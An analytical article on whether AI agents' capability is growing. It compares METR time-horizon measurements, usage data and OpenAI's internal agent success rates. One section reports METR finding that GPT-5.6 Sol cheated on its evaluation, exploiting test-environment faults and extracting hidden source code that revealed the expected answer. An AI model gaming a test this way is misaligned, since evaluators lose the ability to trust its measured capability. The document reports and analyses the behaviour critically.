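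Someone who accepts these results might be 99% sure that capability grew. Using the earlier illustrative ratio of 1.5, the rise at the 99.9th percentile would increase that confidence to 99.3%. If the 95th percentile were also flat, which lowered the combined ratio to 0.75, the confidence would instead fall to 98.7%. Either way, the usage data barely change how sure that person is that the models improved. The data might be more informative about narrower questions, such as whether the improvement extended to real work or to jobs longer than those in the tests.

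### Where the tests become unreliable

According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements in that range as unstable. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If a model completes three of those five tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from 15% to 95%.

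Cheating is another problem. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating, meaning exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating attempts.

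| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

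Below 16 hours, the trend in horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of "nearly five hours" could really be about two hours or about eleven. The doubling time could change as well if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

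Doubling the time horizon doesn't always take the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

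### When tests run out of long tasks

When a test can no longer distinguish between two models, usage data can shift an estimate more because there is less other evidence, but they are no stronger as evidence themselves. Someone who is only 60% sure that capability is still growing on jobs longer than 16 hours would move to 69% after seeing the longest turns lengthen, again with a ratio of 1.5. With the same ratio, someone who is already 99% sure would move only to 99.3%.

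The ratio may even fall for very long jobs. A user can see at once whether a small fix works, but may need days to find out whether a large new system does. Meanwhile, the user may give the agent more work of the same kind, so long turns can become common before anyone knows how often they succeed.

Usage provides a large supply of long jobs, which METR's suite lacks. A company could draw 200 of them at random and have experts check the results. If half had succeeded, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, far smaller than with five tasks. Repeating this later with the same kinds of job would show whether the success rate had changed. Checking so much work would be expensive, and the sample would contain only jobs that people had thought worth giving to an agent. This method would also measure success, and would need turn length at most to find the jobs.

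Tests can also get harder. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Tasks that require judgement still leave plenty of room to measure improvement, though scoring them takes more human work than automatic checks do.

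### Use and success among OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI has published data on both use and success for its own research staff. On 5 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's figures are broadly consistent with this. The median researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August (*Research acceleration*, 2026) to $2,400 a day in October (the November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026), or about two doublings in two months. October's figure was 62% above September's, so growth had slowed a little by the end, to a doubling time of about six weeks. At the 90th percentile, use more than doubled in that last month, to $23,000 a day.

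Spending can also rise without longer turns if people run more agents or choose more expensive models. According to a Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), daily running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

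Success rates also rose, but more slowly than use. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that they had "generally increased" between January and July at several levels of difficulty, defined by how long a task would take a person. However, over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. The November update estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In the late summer, use was doubling about every month, whereas success on the two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Treating the spending trend as a trend in capability would therefore greatly overestimate the speed of progress.

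The technology writer Ramez Naam sees even less progress in these data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predict, and that an estimate based on METR's results is 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI. Part of that gap may arise because METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be a little over threefold.

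A slow-growing 80% horizon is compatible with OpenAI's rising success rates. We can see this by fitting METR's formula to each month's two success rates, treating every task as if its length were the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| | March | October | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 |
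| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6 |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 |

The steepness *b* falls from about 1.0 to 0.66 in this calculation. The agents become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Over seven months of this progress, the 80% horizon would barely change, while the 50% horizon would double about every five months.

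The 80% figures are very uncertain because the calculation extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be just under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 126 and 139 minutes. Still, the 80% horizon matters more to someone who has to rely on an agent without checking its work.

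OpenAI's success rates may also overstate the improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates vary widely by kind of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and, according to the Russian report, at 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The September post reported notable increases between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

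If researchers delegated only monitoring and this kind of coding, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, an increase in monitoring from 9% to 39% of tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real mix is more varied, and OpenAI classified tokens in September, not tasks, so nobody can calculate the actual effect from the published figures. OpenAI could make this possible by publishing success rates for March and October by both kind of work and length. Until then, a task that would take a person four hours is only a rough standard of difficulty, because four hours of monitoring tests an agent very differently from four hours of coding.

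### Reading the two trends together

The table below assumes that an analyst has measured success on the same tasks at both dates, with the same time limit and amount of human help. The tasks must also leave room for improvement, since a model that already completes all of them cannot score higher.

| Longest turns | Success at fixed difficulty | What to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | Capability grew, as the success rate shows. The longer turns may be a result of this or have separate causes. |
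| Rise | Stays flat | There is no sign of greater capability at this difficulty. Look first for changes in users, their work or the product, and for longer waits and slower failures. |
| Stay flat | Rises | Capability grew. Users may not be handing over longer jobs yet, or the agent may be finishing them faster. |
| Stay flat | Stays flat | There is no sign of greater capability at this difficulty, though success on harder tasks may have changed. |
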